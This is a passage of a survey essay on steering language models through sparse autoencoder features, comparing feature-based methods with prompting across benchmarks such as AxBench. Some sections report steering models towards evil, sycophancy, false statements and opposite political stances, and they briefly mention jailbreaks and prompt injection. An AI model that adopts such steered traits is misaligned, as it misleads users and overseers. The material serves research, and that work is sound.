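The choice of comparison matters a lot. If the formal examples are contracts and the casual ones are chat messages about football, the top features may well be about law and sport. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, avoided this problem when they looked for features of informal language in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They collected sentences that use the same word literally and as slang, such as "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". They then ranked each feature by

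Δ = share of slang uses on which it is active − share of literal uses on which it is active

They did this separately in English, Hebrew and Russian and took the top 100 features for each. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists never shared more than seven. Steering with the shared features changed how formal the output was, including in languages they hadn't used in the search.

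No single feature detected slang well. When one feature was active, the token was slang 97% of the time, but that feature was active on only 24% of slang tokens. Others were active on more than 85% of slang tokens but also on many literal ones. A tone may therefore need a group of features, but most contrast methods select only one.

ContrastiveSteer, the method of Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, steers every feature that prefers the target text, each in proportion to its preference. If tᵢ is the average strength of feature i on target text and gᵢ is its average on general text, then

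sᵢ = max(tᵢ − gᵢ, 0) / (the largest such difference for any feature)

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + α · sᵢ

The feature with the strongest preference gets the full push α, and features that prefer general text get none.

The second part of the method sets α. Typical feature strengths vary enormously between SAEs, which is one reason why a good setting for one model can do nothing in another. Joshi and colleagues found a good strength on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and scale it to any new model m:

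α for model m = 5 × (average strength of active features in m) / 1.792

where 5 is the best strength for GPT-2 and 1.792 is GPT-2's average. Active features in the SAE for Gemma 3 1B are about 160 times as strong, so the formula gives 792. At a strength of 5, this model wrote an ordinary story when Joshi and colleagues tried to steer it towards finance. A search over many strengths found that 500 was best, but 792 did nearly as well. Across four models, the formula achieved at least 93% of the improvement that a full search did, which makes it a very cheap way to find a starting point.

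The steering results need more caution. On GPT-2, a classifier assigned 97% of the texts steered toward medicine to that topic, compared with 6% of unsteered texts. The share rose from 7% to 100% for finance and from 11% to 42% for law. But the sample of financial text, which begins "EUR 1 $10 USD $15 USD investment capital", is on topic but of little use. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the settings with the best topic scores made the text much less fluent. They tested topics, not tones, on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The baseline they call clamping is also weaker than the clamping described earlier, because it only multiplies features that are already active.

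They propose a warning sign for failed steering, called contamination. It is the average of zᵢ′(1 − sᵢ) over all features and tokens, so it rises when features unrelated to the target are strong. A badly over-steered text scored 1.03. However, a successful setting for Gemma 3 1B scored 0.30 and one too weak to have any effect scored 0.33, while successful settings for GPT-2 scored 0.002. I doubt anyone could use it without also reading the output.

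### Adding neighbouring features

Feature splitting causes a further problem for contrast methods, because some of the narrower features may rank too low to make the selection. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to recover them. Their method, from August 2026, works on top of any existing ranking:

1. Choose how many features to steer, k, and keep a pool of candidates several times larger.
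2. Take the top-ranked feature as a core feature, and add the few features in the pool whose directions are most similar to it.
3. Move down the ranking and repeat until there are k features in total.
4. Multiply each neighbour's strength by its cosine similarity to the closest core feature. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

They added this step to four ways of ranking features and tested the results on sentiment, toxicity, and conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, the success rate always rose, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points, and fluency hardly changed. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in removing toxicity from Llama 2 7B's text with features ranked by difference in average strength. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, gains were mostly below 3 points, and one result fell slightly.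 Simply selecting ten times as many features made the results worse.

Some of the neighbours make sense and others don't. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, a core feature for "strong frustration or anger" brought in one for profanity, though their similarity was only 0.20. A feature for medical test results had a similarity of 0.44 with one for punctuation marks, and one about differing perspectives in relationships had 0.54 with one about women's health at work. The pairs that make least sense can therefore have the highest similarity, and step 4 then gives them the most weight. These directions may share something that the labels miss. Either way, the method modestly improves a ranking that already works, but it can't fix a poor one. Other methods make more use of the examples. SAE-SSV, for instance, selects features with a statistical test and then trains the steering vector.

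### Why contrast isn't enough

All of these rankings rely on which features are active, so, like labels, they can favor a feature that is common in formal text but doesn't make text formal. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Ordinary texts show how a model responds only to the kinds of activation those texts produce, and steering usually produces other kinds. Two models could therefore behave identically on every text in a sample and still respond in opposite ways to the same steering.

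Their remedy is to use the model's gradient. Let F be the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∇F shows how quickly F changes as each number in the activation changes, so a small push αd changes F by about

α · (d · ∇F)

where d · ∇F is the sum of the products of matching entries. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for a prompt, and checking each further feature takes only one more multiplication by its direction.

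In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that an activation-based method ranked first had almost no effect, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower F in 91–97% of cases where it had any effect. Predictions from activations alone were right in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than chance, perhaps because the activation-based predictor uses only the last token and so often predicts no change.

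The gradient is most reliable for small pushes and needs a specific answer to measure, neither of which suits tone very well. A simpler method is to shorten the list with a contrast, then test what the remaining features do. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 features whose activation frequency differs most between task prompts and neutral ones. It then steers with each one, adds up the absolute changes in all next-token probabilities, and discards any feature whose total is below 0.01.

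### A worked selection for a formal tone

This example shows how these steps might fit together for someone who wants a chat model to write more formally. I made up all the features and numbers.

A label search for "formal" finds three plausible candidates: features for contracts and legal terms, for greetings and sign-offs in letters, and for polite requests. Comparing feature activations on formal and informal text might find others, so the developer writes 200 pairs of messages that differ in formality but not in meaning, such as "The office will be closed on Monday" and "Heads up, no office Monday". The topics vary across pairs, and both versions of each message take the same position. The comparison adds a fourth candidate, labeled "connecting words in long sentences", which the label search missed because its label doesn't mention formality.

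**Output check.** A list of 20 tokens is a poor test of formality, which also depends on things like sentence length and contractions. The developer instead takes new pairs of formal and casual replies and computes

log P(formal reply) − log P(casual reply)

with and without each feature turned up. The last column shows the average change:

| Label | Active on formal messages | Active on casual messages | Shift towards formal replies |
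|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and legal terms | 34% | 2% | 0.9 |
| Greetings and sign-offs | 58% | 12% | 0.1 |
| Polite requests | 45% | 38% | 0.2 |
| Connecting words in long sentences | 71% | 30% | 1.2 |

The greetings feature has the largest contrast, at 46 points, but it detects formal letters and hardly affects the output. The contracts and connecting-words features move on to the next step.

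**Strength sweep.** The developer steers with each finalist on 20 practice prompts and has a judge rate the replies from 0 to 2. The contracts feature turns advice on growing tomatoes into a list of the grower's obligations. The connecting-words feature does better:

| Strength (multiple of the feature's maximum) | Formality | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
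| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.89 |

A strength of 3 scores highest overall, but the developer chooses 2 because it scores almost as high and produces text that reads better.

For the held-out test, the developer fixes the feature and strength and tries 50 prompts on new subjects. As in *SAEScientist-Bench*, the judge compares the steered replies with unsteered and randomly steered ones without knowing which is which. Formality averages 1.1 with the feature and 0.4 in both other cases. The small drop from 1.2 on the practice prompts is normal, because the developer chose the feature and strength that looked best on those prompts. The developer also uses a separate set of yes-or-no questions to check that the model's positions haven't changed along with its tone.

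The random push may be too easy a control, since an unrelated but meaningful feature could also change the style. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses a stricter control, which pushes sets of unrelated features equally hard. Pushing three related features strongly downwards produced placeholders in 7 of 72 texts. At least four of the five unrelated sets produced none, although one of those four broke the text in 54% of cases, compared with 4% for the related set. Damage and a specific effect therefore need separate tests.

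### What remains a matter of judgement

The numbers in such a procedure depend on choices someone makes first. The 200 pairs define what "formal" means. If the formal versions are all stiff and impersonal, the search will find a feature for stiffness, which can pass every test even if the developer wanted courtesy. Choosing a strength of 2 over 3 meant giving up a slightly higher score for better fluency.

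Researchers also have to choose which side effects to look for, because no test covers everything a feature might change. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that properties such as a feature's direction and how often it is active partly predict how widely steering will disturb other features. The best predictors differed from model to model, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

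The hardest decision is when to stop looking. If no candidate passes, the results look much the same whether the SAE has no usable feature for that tone, the contrasting texts were badly chosen, or the tone needs several features together.

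## Does feature steering control text as well as a prompt?

Feature steering usually controls text less well than a prompt does. In the Eiffel Tower replication, a one-line system prompt beat the best steering setting on every measure, and results were mostly similar in larger tests with other concepts. Steering sometimes works better, mainly when the steering vector combines many features or when the model follows the prompt poorly. Several of the strongest results come from using a prompt and a vector together.

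### The AxBench scores

The main evidence is *AxBench*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. It tests steering at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of these four settings, it takes 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for an SAE's features. For every concept, the model answers ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of everyday requests. The aim is a good answer that also includes the concept.

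As in the Eiffel Tower test, an LLM judge rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

In the prompt baseline, a prompt written by another language model comes before the instruction and asks for the concept. SAE steering adds the direction of the feature labeled with the concept. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 get their directions from 144 example replies, half of which contain the concept. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the example replies more likely. LoRA fine-tunes the model on the 72 replies that contain the concept.

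| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

An average of 0.165 is very low, equivalent to scoring 1.5 on one reply in nine and zero on the rest. The prompt's average is equivalent to scoring 1.5 on about six replies in ten. In concept-by-concept comparisons, the prompt beat the SAE feature about 94% of the time. Difference-in-means beat the SAE feature only 59% of the time, so its lead is much less consistent.

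The steering methods even had a small advantage in the scoring, because their strength could be tuned and the prompt had no setting to tune. For each concept, the researchers picked the best of 14 strengths using five of the instructions, then reported its score on the other five.

Prompting also improved the most with the larger model. Its score rose by about half from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, while the SAE scores hardly changed. Current chat models follow instructions far better than either Gemma model, so prompting would probably score even higher on them.

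### Is the test fair to features?

*AxBench* attributes the poor SAE scores partly to the labels. Older OpenAI models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote these labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A wrong label hurts the SAE's score more than the prompt's, because the judge scores the text against the label and the prompt is based on that same label, but the feature may do something else.

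The concept list favours SAEs in one respect. Every concept on it came from a feature's label, so there was always a candidate feature to steer with. A developer who wants a dry, slightly amused tone may not find a feature for it.

The researchers used the 144 examples, rather than the labels, to pick a new feature for each concept. They chose the feature whose activation best separated replies with the concept from replies without it. This raised the SAEs' average score for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing features that detected concepts better therefore didn't improve steering, which is the problem that output scores address. Even the features that passed Arad and colleagues' filter scored only about half as high as the prompt at layer 20 of the 9B model.

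The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were trained on the base model but used to steer the chat version. This mismatch is unlikely to explain much of the poor performance, because the scores on the 9B model were just as low.

### Better labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026. They replace the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure treats each feature as a possible detector for each tag:

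1. Measure the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active.
2. If the share is above a threshold, count the feature as predicting the tag.
3. Compare these predictions with the real tags. A feature scores well if it picks out most posts with the tag and few without it, after an adjustment that makes rare and common tags comparable.
4. Drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then keep the 50 best matches.

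They clamped the chosen features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at layer 17 or layer 32, and scored the replies as *AxBench* does. For several of the eleven forums, the average score came close to the published LoRA score of about 0.6 on this model, roughly three times what *AxBench* reported for SAE features. It is still below the score for prompting, although a subtitle says SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

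Steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the instruction. Some of the sample replies support this. Asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model suggested "Mesozoic Mayhem" and "Fossil Hunters" when a "dinosaur" feature was turned up. Asked to translate "good evening" into French with an "alcohol" feature turned up, it answered correctly but added a warning to drink responsibly. Both replies scored 1.5, so a fairly high score doesn't mean that a user would want the text.

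The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two scores are for different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* and didn't train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting, which they did test on the new tags, also improved, and they suggest this is because the model understands these simpler labels better. LoRA might well have improved enough to stay ahead of features too.

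The two papers also disagree about how *AxBench* set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one value for all features, and they present their own tuning for each feature as a change. But *AxBench*, the better authority on its own method, states that it chose the strength "independently for every concept" and then scaled it by the feature's maximum activation. Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's results also suggests that tuning the strength doesn't explain their improvement. They steered with 100 random features, using the original Neuronpedia labels, and got scores much like the published ones. They probably tuned those strengths individually too, and if so, the improvement came from the choice of features and labels.

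This result is useful but limited. It covers only features that passed a filter, and the same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Also, Stack Exchange tags name subjects, not ways of writing, so finding a feature for a warm tone this way would require a large collection of texts that people had tagged for tone.

### What a prompt does inside the model

Developers train chat models on many examples of following instructions, so a prompt relies on something the model already does well. Feature steering, which Jørgensen and Hansen call "controlled damage", changes the model's residual stream in a way that ordinary training doesn't prepare it for.

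A prompt's effect is also much less uniform than ordinary steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured it by treating the prompt itself as a kind of steering. They take a reply that the model wrote under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and run it through the model twice, once with the instruction and once without. Then they subtract:

Δᵢ = activation of token i with the instruction − activation of token i without it

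The reply is the same in both runs, so Δᵢ is the prompt's effect at token i. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering uses one strength for every token, so a strength that is right for the tokens that matter is too high for the rest.

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), imitates the uneven push:

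x′ᵢ = xᵢ + α · λ(xᵢ) · d

λ(xᵢ) = max(0, w · xᵢ + b)

Here d is a direction and α the overall strength, as before. The new term, λ, scales the push at each token according to that token's activation. Suppose w · xᵢ + b is 2 at the first word of a verdict on the user's idea and −0.5 at the word "the". Then the first token gets a push of 2α and the second gets none. Training adjusts d, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. Training works best on replies in which the prompt succeeded, because the method then doesn't learn from the prompt's failures.

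This resembles the rules of Eshraghi and colleagues, which also steer only some tokens. Those rules steer the tokens furthest from the target, whereas PSR learns which tokens a prompt would steer.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested PSR on the layer-20 concepts from *AxBench*, steering either at that layer or at every layer. The table shows the versions trained to match activations, along with the published scores for other methods:

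| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Equal push at every token, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Equal push at every token, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature, one layer | 0.151 | 0.191 |

PSR beat the prompt at every layer on both models. Its replies included the concept more reliably, although on the smaller model they strayed noticeably further from the question.

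The table also shows that the uneven push accounts for only part of the gain. With steering at one layer of the 9B model, PSR and the equal push score the same. Both score far higher than difference-in-means, which also pushes every token equally but doesn't learn its direction by imitating a prompt, so most of the improvement there comes from the training. Varying the push across tokens adds another 0.07 to 0.09 when steering covers every layer.

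PSR also did well on three unwelcome traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the strength where replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. Averaged over the traits, the every-layer version scored about one point out of 100 higher than the prompt on two Llama models, and 84 against the prompt's 72 on Qwen2.5 7B. PSR did less well on formatting instructions, where even the best version for each model scored below the prompt on two of the four models. Some of these instructions contain a number, as in "include two sections", which a single direction cannot convey.

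PSR doesn't use SAE features, and it needs a prompt that already works, so a developer could simply use that prompt. Steering might better resist prompt injection, in which text from a user or a web page overrides the developer's instructions, because steering isn't part of the text. These benchmarks don't test whether it does.

### Steering only the start of a reply

A prompt also differs from ordinary steering in that all of it comes before the reply. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could also act only once, at the start.

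They begin with attention. Each attention head reads the earlier tokens by taking a weighted average of what they offer. Suppose there are two earlier tokens with a weight of 1 each, offering the values 0 and 2. The head reads 1. Adding a prompt token with a weight of 2 and a value of 5 changes this to

(1 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 5) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 3

Steering can get the same result without the extra token by changing the second token's weight to 3 and its value to 4:

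(1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) = 3

Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a single change to one token's activation can exactly match the effect of adding a token to the prompt. The proof covers one attention head at one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. The attention weights also depend on which token is attending, so a change that is exact for one token may be only approximate for another. In their tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the match generally got worse as the prompt got longer. The theory therefore gives a reason to try brief steering, but doesn't show that it can replace a whole prompt.

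Prefix steering adds a difference-in-means direction to the last token of the prompt, and sometimes to the next few tokens, then leaves the rest of the text unsteered. The tests covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a maths problem. Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the control that came from steering every token, and the model lost less accuracy on general questions or maths problems.

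How steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Prompts did well on sentiment and politeness, the two tasks closest to tone. Steering was more effective at controlling refusals and at getting the model to write its final answer in plain text. Models tend to box their answers to maths problems with a typesetting command, and Zhu and Zhu suggest that a prompt is weaker when it has to overcome such a habit. Prompting worked well when the instruction was to use the box. The same pattern might appear with tone if a chat model is cheerful by default and instructions only partly suppress this, but the study didn't test that.

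A prompt influences the model throughout the reply, but steering once at the start can also be enough, because the model still attends to the altered token when it generates later ones. It also attends to the words that the steering led it to write. For refusals, these words may explain most of the effect, since a reply that opens with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal. They explain less of the effect on maths answers, which come after a long stretch of reasoning. The experiments don't separate the effect of these words from the direct effect of the altered token.

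Prefix steering doesn't use SAE features either. Together with PSR, it shows that steering can compete with a prompt. The low SAE scores in *AxBench* are therefore better explained by the particular directions, and how the software applied them, than by any limit on steering itself.

### Where features beat a prompt

The best result for SAE features compared with a prompt comes from Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. The task is to write one question that would deepen a discussion of a given topic. The questions fall into seven types, such as those about causes, evidence or alternatives. In the steered runs, the instruction doesn't mention a type, so only the features determine it.

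Morise's method, DESSIRT, starts from how often each feature is active on different sets of text. If a feature is active with probability p on one set and q on another, the difference between the sets for that feature is

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. For a feature that is active on 90% of one set and 10% of the other, this comes to 0.53 bits, so the feature tells the two sets apart fairly well. For one that is active on 50% and 40%, it is less than 0.01.

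DESSIRT sums this quantity over all features to measure how far the model's current state is from the target type of question. It then builds a steering vector one feature at a time, at each step choosing the feature and amount that should reduce the total most. It skips any feature that would take the text too far from ordinary questions. Because the calculation includes how steering along one feature changes the others, the method can choose features that a simple contrast would rank low.

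On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with vectors built from 100 features, the shares of questions of the right type were:

| Type of question | Prompt | Features, layer 20 | Features, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Causes | 94.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Scope | 25.5% | 64.0% | 92.5% |
| Consequences | 100% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Implementation | 75.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Evidence | 91.0% | 76.0% | 99.5% |
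| Alternatives | 91.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

Features beat the prompt on five of the seven types at layer 31 and on four at layer 20. All the scores come from settings where the questions stayed fluent and well formed, with an average rating of at least 4.9 out of 5.

The comparison favored steering in several ways. For each question type and layer, the table shows steering's best result from 34 combinations of settings, apparently chosen on the same 200 topics that produced the scores. A lead of three points, as on alternatives at layer 31, is only six questions and could easily be luck. About three-quarters of the features' total lead at layer 31 comes from scope questions, where the prompt did so badly that the model may have misunderstood "scope". A clearer prompt might have fixed that.

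The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, also filtered the examples used to make the steering vectors. Morise built the vectors from more than 10,000 example questions of each type, after removing those the judge classified as the wrong type. The vectors were therefore based on thousands of examples of what the judge would accept, while the prompt contained only an instruction. A fairer test would put some of those examples in the prompt.

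Even so, the result is far better than anything *AxBench* found for SAEs. The task is different because a question on any topic can be about causes or evidence, so the model doesn't have to force an unrelated concept into its answer. Tone can also vary whatever the topic. But 100 features chosen by a calculation are much harder to interpret than a single labeled feature, which removes some of the appeal of using an SAE.

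Morise also tried steering Llama 3.1 8B towards safer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Steering with ten features raised the average harmlessness rating from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5 and also improved fluency. This suggests that steering can make answers safer even when the prompt is a jailbreak, but Morise did not compare it with a system prompt asking for safe answers.

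### Choosing the language of an answer

Like tone, language should last through a whole reply without changing its content, but unlike tone, it is easy to check automatically. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are more active in one language than in five others. They then added a single feature's direction, scaled by the average difference in activation.

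Prompting worked better than feature steering for translation. The steered models received a request to translate an English sentence into "a target language", and only the feature specified which one. Steering produced the right language 92% of the time on average, slightly less often than naming the language in the prompt. But the steered translations scored much lower on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. For German, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18 with steering and 38 with a prompt. The steered translations were mostly correct, but the model kept writing after finishing them, sometimes producing long strings of repeated numbers.

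Answering questions gave the opposite result. Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. The table gives the share of 100 answers that were in the right language and, in brackets, the share of all answers that the judge marked correct:

| Language | Prompt | Feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% (27%) | 38% (27%) | 84% (60%) |
| Spanish | 29% (18%) | 80% (44%) | 95% (64%) |
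| Chinese | 20% (13%) | 82% (46%) | 96% (55%) |

The prompt did badly partly because the models seem to have been base models and the instruction was only a short note after the question. A current chat model would almost certainly answer in Spanish when asked to. Zwirner and colleagues also tried the three best features from the translation task for each language and reported whichever did best. So the result suggests that features are useful when a model follows instructions poorly, but it doesn't show that a feature beats a good prompt on a good chat model.

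For German, neither method worked on its own, but together they more than doubled the share of answers in the right language (last column). With both, answers in the right language were about as likely to be correct as with the prompt alone, except in Chinese, where accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. That difference may not mean much, because there were so few prompted answers in Chinese to compare.

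### Using a prompt and a vector together

Other studies also find that steering adds to a prompt's effect. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined a formatting instruction with single-layer PSR, all four models they tested followed the instruction more often. In Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 86% to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral 7B it rose from 62% to 86%, but coherence fell by six points.

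The test closest to tone control used summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they summarised chats, news and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors to control sentiment, readability, topic and toxicity, and compared the vectors with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the same properties.

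Small models responded more to steering than to prompts. With Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary summaries of news articles averaged −0.08 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Prompting for a more optimistic summary raised the average to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. On larger models, the two methods were about equally effective, but prompts damaged the text much less.

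Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the strongest control and required less steering. In Gemma 3 12B, moving sentiment by half a point in either direction took a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. Weaker steering also does less damage to the text. At strengths above about 2, summaries began to repeat themselves and include invented facts that suited the tone, such as good news that wasn't in the article. Sentiment steering caused more of these problems than readability steering.

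However, adding a prompt didn't protect the text from steering that was too strong. In one Qwen model, combining prompting and steering to control topic hurt the summaries more than steering alone, especially at steering strengths above 1. Braun and colleagues found the best balance at moderate strengths. Their vectors didn't come from an SAE, and of these studies, only the language study combined a prompt with an SAE feature. For tone, a sensible approach would be to write the best possible prompt first, then add weak steering and check whether it helps.

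## How well do features set tone?

SAE features can make a text more positive, and in the main comparison they did so more often than dense steering vectors, which come from activations without an SAE. There is little direct evidence that SAE features can set other tones, because most tests of tone use dense vectors. In those tests, the vectors control broad qualities such as formality or enthusiasm fairly well, but they control exact wording poorly.

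### Training a vector on a few features

The most detailed test of features on tone comes from He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*. Their method needs two classes of text, such as positive and negative film reviews, and builds a steering vector in four steps:

1. Run the texts through the model and the SAE, and divide each feature's variance between the classes by its variance within them. A feature for harsh criticism, strong in nearly all negative reviews and weak in nearly all positive ones, scores high. A feature for actors' names scores about zero. Keep the top 128.
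2. Train 50 linear classifiers to tell the classes apart using only those 128 features, each on a different random sample of the texts. Average their weights.
3. Sort the features by the size of their average weight, and keep the smallest number that separates the classes best.
4. Start from the difference between the two classes' average feature strengths, set every entry outside the chosen features to zero, and adjust the rest by gradient descent.

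Step 4 minimises this loss:

loss = (‖z′ − μ₊‖² − ‖z′ − μ₋‖²) + 0.5 · L + 0.01 · ‖v‖₁

Here z′ contains the feature strengths of a negative text after adding the steering vector v, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average strengths for positive and negative texts. The bracket rewards moving z′ towards μ₊ and away from μ₋. L is a language-modelling loss that penalises poor-quality text, and the last term keeps the entries of v small or zero.

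L matters more than its weight of 0.5 suggests. When the bracket is multiplied out, the squares of z′ cancel and leave

−2 z′ · (μ₊ − μ₋) + a constant

This keeps falling the further v pushes in the positive direction, so the bracket sets no limit on the push. The sparsity term is too small to limit it much, so the limit has to come mainly from L.

He et al. tested SAE-SSV on three base models. For sentiment, the models continued a negative review, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the continuation was positive, on topic and not just repetitive. For politics, the aim was to turn a left-leaning statement into right-leaning text. The table compares SAE-SSV with the most successful of four dense baselines. This was always either contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference-in-means vector, or inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts the outputs of attention heads. The diversity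 columns show how much more or less varied the vocabulary was than in unsteered text.

| Model and task | SAE-SSV success | Best baseline success | SAE-SSV diversity | Baseline diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 63.2% | 45.6% | +0.09 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, politics | 60.5% | 45.2% | +0.11 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 52.8% | 41.2% | +0.08 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B, politics | 61.3% | 45.4% | +0.10 | −0.38 |
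| Gemma 2 9B, sentiment | 48.5% | 42.3% | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B, politics | 55.0% | 39.3% | +0.07 | −0.27 |

SAE-SSV did best in every comparison without making the vocabulary more repetitive. The paper reports that entropy, a second measure of variety, often rose slightly too, but its results show entropy falling in every setting, though by less than with any baseline. On a third task, getting the model to say false things, the lead was smaller (34.1% against 31.2% on Llama).

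All four baselines are steering methods, so these results don't show that SAE-SSV is better than a prompt. A prompt would also have been at a disadvantage with these base models.

The sentiment task also mixes tone with stance. In one example, the prompt is a complaint that a documentary's music is "painfully generic", and the steered model continues by praising the film as a tribute to the unifying force of music. Steering that reverses the opinion doesn't help someone who wants to deliver bad news cheerfully. The political examples have a different problem. After a statement in favour of progressive taxes, the model produced what reads like a news item about a Republican's bill to abolish Arizona's income tax. The paper presents this as a success, but reporting a conservative proposal isn't the same as arguing for it.

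### What the trained vector learned

He and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results for sentiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where "disordered" means incoherent, repetitive, contradictory or irrelevant:

| Version | Success | Disordered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Chosen features, no training | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Training without L | 28.6% | 43.3% |
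| Full method | 63.2% | 13.3% |

The chosen features had almost no effect until training set their strengths. The untrained vector might have been too weak, though, because the method first scales it to length 1. Training without L produced the most disordered text, as one would expect from the algebra.

Only some of the features in the finished vectors are clearly related to the intended tone or stance. On Llama, the largest weight turns down "negative sentiments towards characters in movies", and another large one turns up mentions of achievements in entertainment. But the top ten also include features for punctuation and legal injunctions. On Gemma 2 9B, the third-largest weight turns down discussions of film quality and storytelling, even though the text being generated is a film review. The political vector for Llama most strongly turns down references to colonisation, followed by critiques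 of exercise and fitness.

Such a vector may not work well on other text. GPT-4o mini wrote the training reviews, so He and colleagues tried the Llama vector on reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. Success rose from 20.2% without steering to only 37.8% with it, and disordered text rose from 16.7% to 28.7%. Both sets of reviews were about films, so the vector had probably captured something specific to the synthetic reviews. The vector for false statements had a similar problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Success rose from 32.4% to 48.9%, but disordered text rose from 9.8% to 41.3%.

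### Features for personality and emotion

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) steered a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, using one feature at a time. They targeted the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some of these, especially extraversion and agreeableness, show up in text largely as tone.

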